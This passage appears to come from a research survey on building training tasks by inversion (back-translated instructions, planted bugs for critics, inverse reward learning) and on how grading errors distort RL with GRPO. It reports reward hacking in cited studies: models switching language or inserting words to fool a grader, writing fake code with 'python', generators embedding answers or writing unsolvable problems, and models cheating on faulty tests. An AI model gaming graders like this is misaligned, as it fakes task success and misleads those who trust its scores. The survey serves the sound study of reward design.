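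Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025), in *GPT, But Backwards*, tried to recover random prompts of one to three tokens from a small model. Given 100 tokens of the model's output, their search found the exact prompt only about 17% of the time. When they also supplied the score the model gave to every possible next token, the search succeeded 94% of the time. Most of the failures with text alone were therefore probably due to a lack of information in the text rather than a weak search.

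### Omitted and invented requirements

Suppose a developer finds this note: "Please bring a raincoat and a lunch without nuts. The buses leave at 8." A generator could write any of these instructions for it:

| Instruction | Relation to the note | What many such pairs would teach |
|---|---|---|
| Tell parents that the buses leave at 8 and that children need a raincoat and a nut-free lunch | The note meets every requirement | To follow instructions |
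| Remind parents about tomorrow's school trip | The instruction omits the time and the nut ban | To make up details |
| Remind parents about the trip in a rhyming poem | The instruction invents a requirement | To ignore requirements |

The first instruction could be worded in hundreds of other ways, and all of them would be good training data. Li and colleagues train the model to produce the reply when it sees the instruction, so nobody compares the instruction with a planted one, and other valid instructions do no harm. They would be a problem if a solver had to write the instruction and a grader accepted only one version.

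Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) make use of this variety in *FineInstructions*. They turned real users' questions into about 18 million templates, matched these to documents, and kept an average of about three instructions per document, each with an answer drawn mostly from the document's own words. On three benchmarks, models trained from scratch on these pairs gave better replies than models trained on the original documents.

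An omission is harder to judge than an invented requirement. Real users often write vague requests, and a helpful reply has to fill in some details. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a study of how narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour, prompts its generator for a "concise, generic user question" that the text would answer. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) treats generic instructions as failures when they lose the details of the original task. Both choices can be sensible. A general article can answer a general question, but a reply that sorts animals into two groups makes little sense if the instruction doesn't name the groups.

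One remedy is to add the missing requirements. In *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave a model existing instructions and replies and asked which further requirements each reply already met, such as a particular style. The model then checked its list and dropped any requirement that the reply didn't meet. For length, a program counted the words and chose a random range around the total. A 340-word reply might get the requirement "300 to 400 words" or "250 to 350 words", both of which it meets.

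The resulting dataset has 13,500 examples with about seven requirements each. A model trained on it scored 54.5% on a benchmark of requirements that a program can check. A similar model scored 53.9% after training on data in which GPT-4 wrote the requirements first and then tried to meet them. On a second benchmark, the first model scored 43.3% and the second 44.9%. Adding requirements after the reply was written therefore worked about as well, and it avoids training on replies that fail to meet their requirements.

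*HSS-Synth* (Peng, Zhao et al., 2026) came closer to a forward check. It had a model answer each new instruction, then judge whether the answer agreed with the original text on the main points. This catches invented requirements and missing details, but it also rejects instructions that are merely open-ended. "Write a poem about autumn" would fail for almost any original poem, because the model would write a different one. An instruction has to describe the text closely to pass, so the generator states the text's genre, length, structure and main points.

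The check, which discarded pairs that didn't match, raised a model's average score across eight abilities from 51.3% to 55.2%. About 60% of the gain came from tasks with long texts, and the score for following instructions did not change. That score rose from 38.7% to 47.7% only when the researchers also replaced the replies. A model wrote each new reply using both the instruction and the original text, and followed the instruction where the two conflicted.

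### When a critic finds the wrong flaw

When a developer trains a critic on planted flaws, the recorded location is the one correct answer only if the original work had no flaws.

Suppose 47 children and 3 teachers are going on a trip in buses that hold 12 people and cost 150 euros each. A dataset contains this solution:

1. 47 divided by 12 is a little under 4, so the school needs 4 buses.
2. 4 × 150 = 600, so the school pays 600 euros.

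A generator changes the 600 in step 2 to 650 and records step 2 as the planted answer. One critic reports that 4 × 150 is 600 and is rewarded. Another correctly reports that step 1 leaves out the teachers, so 50 people need 5 buses and the school pays 750 euros. The mistake in step 1 is more serious, because correcting only step 2 still gives the wrong total. But the recorded answer is step 2, so the second critic gets no reward, and training makes such reports less likely.

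Tests of finished critics suggest that this could happen often. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) uses 30 documents with five planted errors each, and counts a critic's correct report of any other defect as a false positive. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers planted false claims in source material and had model judges look for errors in answers based on it. They then reviewed 25 cases in which a judge had flagged an answer that avoided the planted claim. In 22 cases, the answer contained a different, real error. Two more were labelling mistakes, one was unclear, and none was a definite false alarm.

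Human-compiled lists of flaws have the same problem. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) reviewed 100 system-generated criticisms of scientific papers, none of which matched anything on a reference list. It judged 40 of the criticisms real but more specific than the list, 27 plausibly valid, and only 13 wrong. These samples are small, and a critic early in its training would probably raise more false alarms. Even so, a grader that treats every unmatched criticism as false would penalize many correct ones.

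Ignoring unmatched reports has the opposite drawback, because a critic could then list every imaginable fault and be sure to include the planted one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test that also gives each reviewer a clean copy of the paper, with no planted errors, and counts any errors reported in it as false alarms. However, the clean copy may still contain the authors' own mistakes, and a reviewer who finds one loses marks.

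### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) avoided rewarding the critic only for finding the planted flaw. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.

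The same contractors then compared four critiques of the altered code. They rated separately whether each critique mentioned the planted bug, missed any other severe problem, raised trivial complaints, or reported fake problems. They also ranked the critiques overall. A reward model learned to predict this ranking, and the critic, CriticGPT, was trained against that reward model. A critique that found a real, unplanted bug could therefore earn credit if the contractor recognized the bug.

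The planted bug made the contractors' judgements more consistent. When they compared critiques of unaltered code with no known bug, they often disagreed about which was better, and critics trained only on such comparisons did much worse. So a planted answer can help a grader even when the grader also accepts other answers.

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural bugs made by ChatGPT. The inserted bugs were more severe on average. They were also harder for people to spot, partly because the researchers included only natural bugs that a human rater had already caught. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on natural bugs and in more than 80% on inserted bugs.

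However, the critic did better relative to ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones, and training on inserted bugs taught it to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among them. The researchers partly made up for this with a search procedure that produces longer critiques, but these also contain more fake problems.

They also looked for unplanted mistakes in ChatGPT answers that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, contractors who saw its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters without critiques marked such answers down as heavily only 6% of the time.

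### Planted errors and natural errors

The kinds of errors CriticGPT misses suggest that a critic may learn what planted errors look like instead of learning to check the work. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using small models that solved multiplication problems and 4 × 4 Sudokus. They inserted wrong steps into correct solutions, followed each with an admission of the mistake and the correct step, and trained the models to imitate the admission and correction.

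One model recognized 94% of planted errors in Sudoku but only 8% of natural errors, which a model makes on its own. In multiplication, another model recognized 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. The planted errors were not obviously unrealistic. When Wu and colleagues sampled 10,000 planted errors for the same multiplication step, they found exact matches for at least 95% of the natural errors they had collected. They suspect that natural errors depend on their context in a way that random ones don't. They trained their models by imitation, though, so the result may not apply to critics trained by reinforcement learning.

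*Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) reports a less controlled comparison, using a system that answers questions by querying databases. The system's model-based checks held back 70–90% of answers with planted errors, while the system as a whole held back 43.7% of its own wrong answers. The first figure overstates how well the checks detect planted errors, because the system also held back more than a third of the same answers before the errors were planted.

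One way to get more natural errors is to collect those a model makes by accident. In *BugPilot* (2025), bugs that an AI agent introduced on purpose were less varied and usually much simpler than real ones. The researchers also asked the agent to add a feature to a program, and kept the cases where it unintentionally broke something. These accidental bugs were the hardest for all three models tested.

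In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) had a single model plant bugs in real software and learn to repair them. When a repair fails, the broken result becomes a new task, so the model also trains on mistakes it didn't intend. Its scores rose by 10.4 and 7.8 points on two benchmarks of real software problems described in ordinary language, though it hadn't trained on those descriptions. This is good evidence that skills learned on planted bugs can transfer to natural ones, at least for repair tasks.

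### Rewarding the result instead of the location

A repair task also makes it easier to accept unexpected answers. As in CLI-Gym, Wei and colleagues' solver earns its reward if the relevant tests pass. To make sure a planted bug is real, the system requires it to make some tests fail. It also restores the altered files one at a time and rejects the bug if restoring any one of them fixes none of the failing tests.

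In an example from *BuggyMLE* (2026), a planted flaw makes a machine-learning program add random noise to the predictions it submits. The trained agent removed the noise and restored the program's full performance. It also made an unnecessary change elsewhere, but this did not reduce performance, which is what the researchers measure.

*Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) applies the same principle to reasoning. A model corrupts a stretch of its own solution, continues from there, and earns a reward if it still reaches the right final answer. It doesn't have to name the corrupted step. In the bus problem, a solver that noticed the missing teachers would reach 750 euros, but it would earn the reward only if the answer key said 750 instead of repeating the dataset's mistaken 600.

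Critics can also provide evidence that can be checked automatically. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) made 7,358 faulty programs by changing one thing in a correct program, such as turning a plus into a minus, and kept only changes that made at least one test fail. The critic can show that a program is faulty by giving any input the program handles wrongly, without finding the altered line. Half of the training programs are unaltered, and the critic earns 0.3 for calling a program correct but nothing for giving a counterexample to an unaltered one. If an unaltered program had a real bug that the tests missed, the critic would earn more by calling the program correct than by exposing the bug.

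In *SPC* (2025), a generator plants a wrong step in a solution and a critic has to spot it. The system keeps the altered step only if a solver succeeds at least 75% of the time when continuing from the original step and never when continuing from the altered one. If the generator changed the buses' capacity from 12 to 13, the new number would contradict the question, but 47 children would still need 4 buses, so the system would probably discard the change. The system could keep a true but misleading step if the solver never recovered from it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar contest between a generator and a model that judges individual steps.

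A critic can also judge the work as a whole, without locating the flaw. In *Proof-RM*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to classify mathematical proofs as correct or incorrect. Three language models checked each proof five times in total, and the researchers kept it only if all five verdicts agreed. People then checked samples from each group of proofs, and the researchers dropped any group in which the models' verdicts differed too often from theirs. With these labels, a critic can reject a proof for any real flaw, but it will still lose its reward if all five checks missed that flaw.

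### Values inferred from choices

Developers also work backwards from people's choices to the values behind them. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each state or action, and an agent acts to collect as much reward as possible. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied how to recover the reward function from an agent's behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour, since every choice is then equally good, so they preferred reward functions under which the observed actions clearly beat the alternatives. As with Tikhonov regularization, this preference makes up for information that the data lack.

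More data cannot always solve this. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data of a given kind. A common model of human preferences says that a person prefers reply A to reply B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

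Rewards of 3 and 1 give a probability of about 88%, and so do rewards of 103 and 101, because only the difference matters. This ambiguity is harmless if the rewards are used only to pick the better reply.

Other ambiguities matter more. Suppose a person always prefers A to B and B to C, without the occasional inconsistency that this formula assumes. Rewards of 3, 1 and 0 fit these choices, and so do 3, 2.9 and 0. If an agent must choose between a certain B and an even chance of A or C, the gamble is worth 1.5 on average under both sets of rewards, so it is better than B under the first set and worse under the second. Skalse and colleagues conclude that whether an ambiguity is acceptable depends on how the developer will use the reward. A reward that produces good behaviour in one environment may produce bad behaviour in another where the same actions have different consequences.

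Written principles are no easier to infer. Some developers train models with a *constitution*, a list of principles for judging replies. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) extracts such a list from preference data. A language model proposes principles that could explain people's choices, and the system merges similar ones, tests how well each predicts the choices, and keeps the best. This forward check can show that a constitution reproduces the data, but not that people had those principles in mind.

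Suppose that in every pair of replies, people chose the one that was both shorter and more accurate. "Choose the shorter reply" and "choose the more accurate reply" then predict the data equally well, and testing them on more pairs of the same kind won't distinguish them. They disagree only when the longer reply is more accurate. A model trained on the first principle could therefore be brief at the expense of accuracy. Findeis and colleagues also propose using such principles to find undesirable biases in the people who compare replies. The first principle could still help with this, because the developer could learn from it that length predicts people's choices, even if they wanted accuracy.

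## How a second valid answer distorts the reward

When 47 children need 4 buses, each bus can hold 12, 13, 14 or 15 of them, but exact-match grading rewards only the planted 12. A solver that finds all four numbers and picks one with equal probability earns an average reward of 1/4, even though every answer it gives is correct. On average, three quarters of its answers are *false negatives*, correct answers that the grader marks wrong. A solver that always answered 14 would earn nothing, the same as one that always gave the wrong answer 16.

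### One group of eight answers

GRPO converts each reward r into an advantage, which sets how strongly an update makes that answer more or less likely:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

The mean and the standard deviation (a measure of spread) are those of the rewards in the group. Suppose the solver answers the bus question eight times and gives each valid number twice. The two 12s earn 1 and the other six answers earn 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The advantages are then

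- for each 12: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- for each 13, 14 or 15: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

A forward check would have given all eight answers a 1, so the update would have left the solver unchanged, as it should when every answer is correct. Exact-match grading instead pushes the solver towards 12 and away from the other six correct answers. If the solver had answered 16 both times it answered 15, those two wrong answers would also have received −0.58.

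If a share m of the group matches the planted answer, each match has an advantage of √((1 − m)/m) and each miss has one of −√(m/(1 − m)). With one match in eight, these are +2.65 and −0.38. A question with more valid answers therefore tends to produce fewer matches, each with a larger advantage. With 100 equally likely answers, only about 8% of groups of eight would contain the planted one, and the solver would learn nothing from the rest.

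After many updates on this one question, the solver would answer 12 nearly every time. Since 12 is correct, the trained solver would pass a forward check here. But the solver would have stopped giving the other three answers, and training would have discouraged the reasoning behind them, such as working out how large the buses could be.

Some of this narrowing would happen even with a perfect grader. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) models GRPO mathematically and finds that the correct answer with the highest starting probability eventually displaces the other correct ones. In this model, an answer's share of the correct answers grows if it exceeds the sum of all the squared shares. Suppose 14 makes up 40% of the solver's correct answers and 12, 13 and 15 make up 20% each. The sum is 0.16 + 3 × 0.04 = 0.28, so the share of 14 grows and the others shrink. This continues only while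 the solver also gives some wrong answers, because a group of eight correct answers causes no update. With a forward check, the solver could therefore end up giving the correct answer it was initially most likely to give, instead of the developer's answer that exact-match grading would reinforce.

### What earns the most reward

Training covers many questions, and the solver can't see which number the developer hid in a new one. Let p(a) be the probability that the hidden number is a, given the wording of the question, and let π(a) be the probability that the solver answers a. The average reward is

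Σ π(a)·p(a),

summed over all possible answers. This is a weighted average of the values p(a), so it can't exceed the largest of them. The solver earns the most by always giving the number that the developer most probably hid.

Suppose that among questions worded like this one, the hidden number is 12 in 40% of cases, 15 in 30%, 14 in 20% and 13 in 10%. Different ways of answering would then earn these rewards:

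| The solver's answer | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always 12 | 0.40 |
| Each number as often as developers hide it | 0.30 |
| Each valid number equally often | 0.25 |
| The full list: 12, 13, 14 and 15 | 0 |
| "Several answers fit" | 0 |

The last two replies describe the question most accurately, but neither matches the planted number. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) makes a similar conjecture about science problems, that guessing and checking always beats giving up if the reward depends only on matching the final answer. The paper does not test this by training a model.

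Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, also argue that such rewards encourage a model to guess and to concentrate on its most likely answer. They trained models on medical cases with several plausible diagnoses. A model trained to give one diagnosis was right 50% of the time, while the first diagnosis from a model trained to give three was right 42% of the time. But when the single-answer model made three separate attempts, it often repeated itself and covered fewer of the plausible diagnoses than the three-answer model did. This fits the derivation, although the two models also received different instructions.

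The argument assumes that the hidden numbers follow a pattern the solver can learn. This is likely when people or models wrote the original questions, because writers favour some numbers over others. If a program picked each hidden number evenly at random from the valid answers, each answer would earn 1/4 on average, and the solver would have no reason to prefer 12 on a question it hadn't seen. The full list would still earn nothing. If the same questions came up several times in training, the solver could also memorize their planted answers.

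A less strict grader would also change the result, since one that searched the reply for the number 12 would reward the full list. If few of the training questions had several answers, most of the reward would come from calculating correctly, and learning the developer's habits would add little. The solver must also produce the planted answer occasionally, because in Rad and colleagues' model, GRPO can't raise an answer's probability from zero.

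### Random and systematic errors

Rad and colleagues measure a grader's usefulness by

J = (share of correct answers it accepts) − (share of wrong answers it accepts).

A perfect grader has J = 1, and one that guesses at random has J = 0. In their model, wrong answers disappear whenever J is positive, and a lower positive J only slows this. At J = 0 the solver drifts without improving, and below 0 it gets worse. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python problems and altered the rewards at random, accuracy rose or fell depending on the sign of J, as predicted.

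For a solver that chooses evenly among the four bus sizes, exact-match grading has J = 1/4 − 0 = 1/4. The model would therefore predict slow but successful learning, but it assumes that the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct. If the grader rejected three quarters of correct answers at random, 12, 13, 14 and 15 would all earn 1/4 on average, so the reward would not favor 12. Exact-match grading does favor 12, because it always accepts 12 and rejects the other three.

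*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls errors of the first kind random noise and errors that depend on the question and the answer *systematic*. A solver can learn to avoid or trigger a systematic error, so the error's rate can change during training. On the bus question, the grader would reject 75% of correct answers at first and almost none by the end, because the solver would have learned to answer 12. A low false-negative rate late in training could therefore mean that the solver has learned to guess the planted answers.

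A second valid answer causes only false negatives, as long as the planted answer is correct. If the planted answer is wrong, the grader can also produce a *false positive*, which is a wrong answer that it accepts. In the earlier ticket example, the dataset's total was wrong, so exact-match grading would accept that total and reject the correct one.

Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by training small models to add and subtract decimals with deliberately faulty graders. With an accurate grader, the average reward rose from about 0.2 to 0.9. One faulty grader rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, and another rejected every correct answer written in English. Both faulty graders delayed learning, but the models eventually reached similar accuracy. To get past the second grader, one model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repeated English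 words that confused the language-detection software.

False positives did more damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of grading errors, reports that one model began to write imitation code with arbitrary results when the grader accepted any answer containing the word "python". Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate grader. Accepting any answer containing "Certainly" did less harm because the model could add the word to correct work, but accuracy still stalled at 64.3%.

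These results suggest that rejecting a second valid answer is less dangerous than accepting a wrong one. However, when graders rejected correct answers, Egashira and colleagues' models could satisfy them by changing an answer's format or language while keeping the same number. On the bus question, the solver has to change the number itself, and the text may give no clue about which number the developer hid. Learning could then stall instead of slowing down.

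### Tasks with no solution

If a question states that 47 children need 9 buses, a solver that explains why this is impossible earns 0. If all eight attempts do this, they all earn 0 and the solver isn't updated. The developer has wasted some computing time but hasn't taught the solver anything false.

Problems that are merely too hard have the same effect. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) finds that a small model failed 147 of 2,000 competition problems in all 64 attempts, and that such problems contribute almost nothing to training with GRPO. A developer can't tell from the rewards alone whether a question is impossible or just too hard for the solver.

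An impossible question does more harm when a guess happens to match the planted answer. In the earlier question where the 47 children *fill* 4 buses, a solver that rounds 11.75 up will match the planted 12. If one attempt in eight rounds up and the other seven explain that the question is impossible, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each explanation gets −0.38. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) draws a similar distinction between *active* wrong labels, which the model's attempts can match, and *inactive* ones, which they can't.

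Wrong labels may do harm even if they rarely match the model's answers. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced the answers to mathematics problems with random values, such as whole numbers up to 1,000. Training on these lowered a model's accuracy by 6.7 to 27.8 percentage points, depending on the benchmark.

### Tasks with an unstable solution

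When a small change in the data changes the answer a lot, the reward depends on how much error the grader tolerates. In the earlier savings question, the developer hid an interest rate of 3%, but any rate from about 2.26% to 3.05% fits. A grader that allows a 1% relative error accepts only 2.97% to 3.03%, so it rejects nearly all the valid rates.

With a wider tolerance, the grader accepts some wrong answers and still rejects some correct ones. If it allows an error of 15%, it accepts answers from 2.55% to 3.45%. It still rejects 2.3%, which fits the question, but now accepts 3.4%, which doesn't fit because the savings would grow to about 1,400 euros instead of 1,300.

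Egashira and colleagues tested a grader that accepted nearly correct answers. After about 50 training steps, it was accepting almost every wrong answer because the model had learned to answer within the accepted range, and learning stalled. The researchers then halved the range by accepting errors on only one side of the correct answer. This grader accepted fewer wrong answers at first but produced worse models, apparently because it trained them to answer too high or too low.

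Such tolerances exist in real graders. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that found a mathematics checker accepting answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A solver that made a counting error could therefore earn the full reward.

### How much error is harmless

Ordinary mathematics graders reject many correct answers. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) re-examined about 226,000 answers that a model had given to problems from a large training collection and that a standard checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found only one mistake. The checker had rejected them mainly because of differences in language, formatting and notation, so most of them probably expressed the planted answer in another form.

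Xu and colleagues also measured the effect on GRPO, using eight attempts per question. Early in training, the checker rejected all eight attempts on 50% of the questions, while the language models rejected all eight on only 35%. The solver therefore could not learn from about 15% of the questions. Adding a small model to recheck rejected answers raised scores by up to 10% on a benchmark of hard-to-check answers. Gupta and Joshi put the gain at 2.6 to 2.8 points.

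Other experiments found that models can tolerate a good deal of grading error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 374 basic Python problems, using unit tests as the grader, and reversed the test results for some groups of attempts. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score was within 1 point of the score without errors, and with 30% it was about 2 points lower. These differences were smaller than the uncertainty, but performance dropped substantially at 40%.

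Reversing a whole group changes the sign of every advantage in it but not the size. With 20% of groups reversed, 80% of the updates point the right way and 20% point the wrong way, which leaves 60% of the original push on average. Reversing individual attempts at random did more harm. At a rate of 10%, the final score fell from 0.884 to 0.863, though this result comes from two runs.

Gupta and Joshi report a similar result from Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions. A seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen family still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without reversals. But a Llama model of about the same size collapsed when they reversed the rewards on only 30%.

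Zhu and Kang trained a Qwen model on mathematics problems labelled with the same model's own wrong answers. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 and 10.0 points lower on the AIME than a model trained on correct labels. Replacing only 10% of the correct labels with wrong ones lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. They also checked 600 database questions and corrected the 372 that had errors. Training on the uncorrected versions lowered accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across several models.

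These findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Plesner and colleagues made a new decision about whether to reverse a group each time a question came up, so errors on the same question could cancel out. Zhu and Kang's labels stayed wrong throughout. They were also easy to match because they came from the model's own mistakes, and the model's average training reward was 149% higher with them than with correct labels. Exact-match grading of the bus question makes the same error every time, like Zhu and Kang's labels, but it rewards a correct answer, so its effect on accuracy is probably milder.

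The length and design of training also matter. If errors only slow learning, a model that trains for a fixed time will still finish with a lower score. In one of Rad and colleagues' experiments with J = 0.3, close to the 0.25 in the bus example, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. El Mansouri and colleagues, also covered in the review, found that random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. They penalized the model for moving far from its starting point and left out *clipping*, the usual limit on how much one update can change an answer's probability. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test.

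### When random rewards appear to work

The most surprising evidence for tolerance comes from an experiment with random rewards. Shao and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi summarize, found that rewarding a Qwen mathematics model at random raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse under random rewards, and most of the Qwen model's gain disappeared on the newer 2025 AIME.

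Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping strengthened the model's existing, useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code. Others suspect that the model had seen the benchmark during earlier training and that random rewards helped bring out memorized answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) attributes the gains to the strength of the original model. Gupta and Joshi note that the paper found improvements outside the Qwen family and concluded that the effect of clipping was too small to explain them.

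*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that these effects depend on the model being trained as well as on which answers earn a reward. Two versions of an OLMo model, taken from different stages of its training, received the same stored answers and the same random rewards, but one improved more on average.

A higher score after training on inverted tasks is therefore weak evidence that the labels were good. The developer would also need to train a copy of the original model with random rewards and test both trained models on problems written after the original model's training ended. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used a Qwen model, so many results could share this problem.

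### Training on questions with several answers

Most of these experiments altered correct rewards or supplied wrong labels, and none set out to train on inverted tasks with known solution sets. Zhu and Kang found real cases of multiple valid answers but removed them. Results from an earlier dataset of supposedly wrong labels had suggested that models can learn from entirely incorrect data. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16.4% of those labels were correct, and that the answer key listed only some of the valid answers in 9.0% of the dataset. The 9.0% figure probably overstates how common such problems are, because the dataset contains only problems where a model's answer had failed to match the key.

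Coding benchmarks have similar faults. *EvilGenie* (2025) identifies nine of 154 hard problems whose tests either accept only one of several valid outputs or contradict the problem's rules, and reports that models cheated much more often on these problems.

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest experiment to training on ill-posed tasks. In *A²Search*, they studied questions that a model answers by searching Wikipedia. They generated about four million attempts at 49,938 questions and had four language models judge whether the evidence supported each alternative to the recorded answer. An alternative counted if at least three of the four models accepted it, and people agreed with 96% of a sample of these decisions. At least one alternative answer was found for 19% of the questions, and for 27.6% in one of the three source datasets.

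Zhang and colleagues then trained two solvers on the same questions. One could give several answers and earned a reward for covering the accepted ones without adding wrong ones. The other gave a single answer and earned a reward only for matching the recorded one. With seven-billion-parameter models, the first solver averaged 48.4% on four benchmarks and the second averaged 44.4%. The gap was larger with three-billion-parameter models, which averaged 43.1% and 35.8%.

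The comparison doesn't show how much of this gap came from penalizing correct answers. The score gives partial credit, so a solver can raise its score by hedging between answers. Suppose the recorded answer is 12 with probability 0.4 and 15 with probability 0.3. Answering only 12 earns 0.4 on average. Giving both numbers earns 2/3 whenever either is right, or about 0.47 on average, without any better information about the question. Zhang and colleagues' larger solver averaged 1.51 answers per question, so some of its lead may come from hedging.

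Many of their alternatives also come from vague wording, unlike those in the bus question. For example, one question asks where a sultan died, and both Constantinople and a palace within the city count as answers. To isolate the effect of exact-match grading, a researcher would have to train the same solver twice on questions like the bus question, changing only whether the grader accepted 13, 14 and 15.

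## What generators and solvers learn from defective tasks

Developers can train a generator with reinforcement learning too, so that it learns from its rewards which tasks to write. They usually want tasks that are hard for the solver, and the simplest reward for this is the share of the solver's attempts that fail, or 1 − accuracy.

Under this rule, a question with no solution earns the highest reward. If the generator writes that 47 children fill 4 buses and asks how many each bus holds, a careful solver never gives the planted 12, so the question earns the full reward of 1. A sound question about the price of 47 tickets might earn nothing. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, describe this as a critical flaw in basic *self-play*, where a generator and a solver train against each other, because the generator can raise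 its reward by writing invalid problems without learning to write harder valid ones. *MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark for which models write the problems, identifies "the central design challenge" as making problems that are at once hard, well-posed and unambiguously verifiable.

### Labels decided by a vote

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, start with no tasks and no labels. They make a generator and a solver from the same model. The generator writes a mathematics question, the solver answers it ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of attempts that agree with the label, the generator earns

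1 − 2·|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for writing many similar questions. The reward is highest when half the attempts agree and falls to 0 when they all do. The trained generator then writes 8,000 questions. The researchers keep those on which three to seven of the ten attempts agree, and train the solver to match the labels.

Because the label comes from a vote, it can be wrong even when the question is sound. Suppose six of ten attempts at the original bus question give 3 11/12, without rounding up, and the other four give 4. The vote makes 3 11/12 the label, the question passes the filter, and training makes the correct answer less likely.

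Huang and colleagues argue that the filter also improves quality, because very low agreement often means that a question is ambiguous or ill-posed. This should work for a question with hundreds of valid answers, on which ten attempts would rarely agree. It doesn't work for the inverted bus question, which has only four valid answers, so at least three of any ten correct attempts must agree. If a solver never made a mistake and chose evenly among 12, 13, 14 and 15, the question would pass the filter about 99.8% of the time. Under the same conditions, the earlier question about sharing sweets, which has eight valid answers, would pass about three times in four.

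R-Zero improved its solvers at first. A four-billion-parameter model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.6% to 49.1% over 45 training steps, then fell to 46.5% by step 60. Smaller models peaked earlier. Without the filter, the peak score dropped to 47.4%, and the average on general reasoning benchmarks from 31.2% to 26.7%. The researchers suggest that ambiguous and ill-posed questions contributed to these losses. But the filter also removes questions that are too easy or too hard, so the experiment doesn't show how much each kind mattered.

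### Rewarding moderate difficulty

In *Beyond Pass@1*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe SvS, a system that takes a model's correct solution to a hard problem and has the same model write a new problem from it. The new problem should have the same answer as the original, so SvS reuses the original's trusted label.

Liang and colleagues reward the generator for a new problem only if the share of attempts that reach the original answer falls within a set range. They found that the model could easily exploit a simpler reward, which required at least one matching attempt, by putting hints, or even the answer itself, into the problem. Under their rule, a problem that every attempt solves, or that none does, earns a negative reward. Absolute Zero similarly gives its generator no reward in either case.

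The range excludes most giveaways and most impossible problems, but a problem with a missing condition can fall inside it. Suppose the original problem asks for the *smallest* number of seats per bus that lets 47 children travel in 4 buses, and the new version leaves out "smallest". The answer 12 is still correct, but so are 13, 14 and 15. A solver that always answered the original correctly might match the label on only a quarter of its attempts at the new version. The omission makes an easy problem look moderately hard, so the generator may earn a reward for it.

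SvS nevertheless raised the chance that a 32-billion-parameter model would solve a problem in at least one of 32 attempts, by 18.3 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and 22.8 points on the 2025 AIME. Ordinary RLVR brought little improvement on this measure in either year. Across all the experiments, SvS beat ordinary RLVR by about 3 points on average. In these runs, any harm from badly rewritten problems was therefore smaller than the benefit of varied ones.

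### Checking validity before paying for difficulty

Lai and colleagues separate the two requirements in a system called VHG. The generator writes a problem x together with a reference answer y\*, and a validity checker V accepts the pair (V = 1) or rejects it (V = 0). The generator's reward is

R(x, y\*) = V(x, y\*) · (1 − accuracy),

where accuracy is the share of the solver's attempts that are correct. An impossible problem now earns nothing if the checker recognizes it, however often the solver fails.

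The researchers first tested this on integration. The generator writes a function and a proposed integral. SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, differentiates the integral and checks whether the result equals the function. Before reinforcement learning, 30.6% of the generator's pairs passed. The share rose to 65.2% after 50 training steps and to 75.5% after 200.

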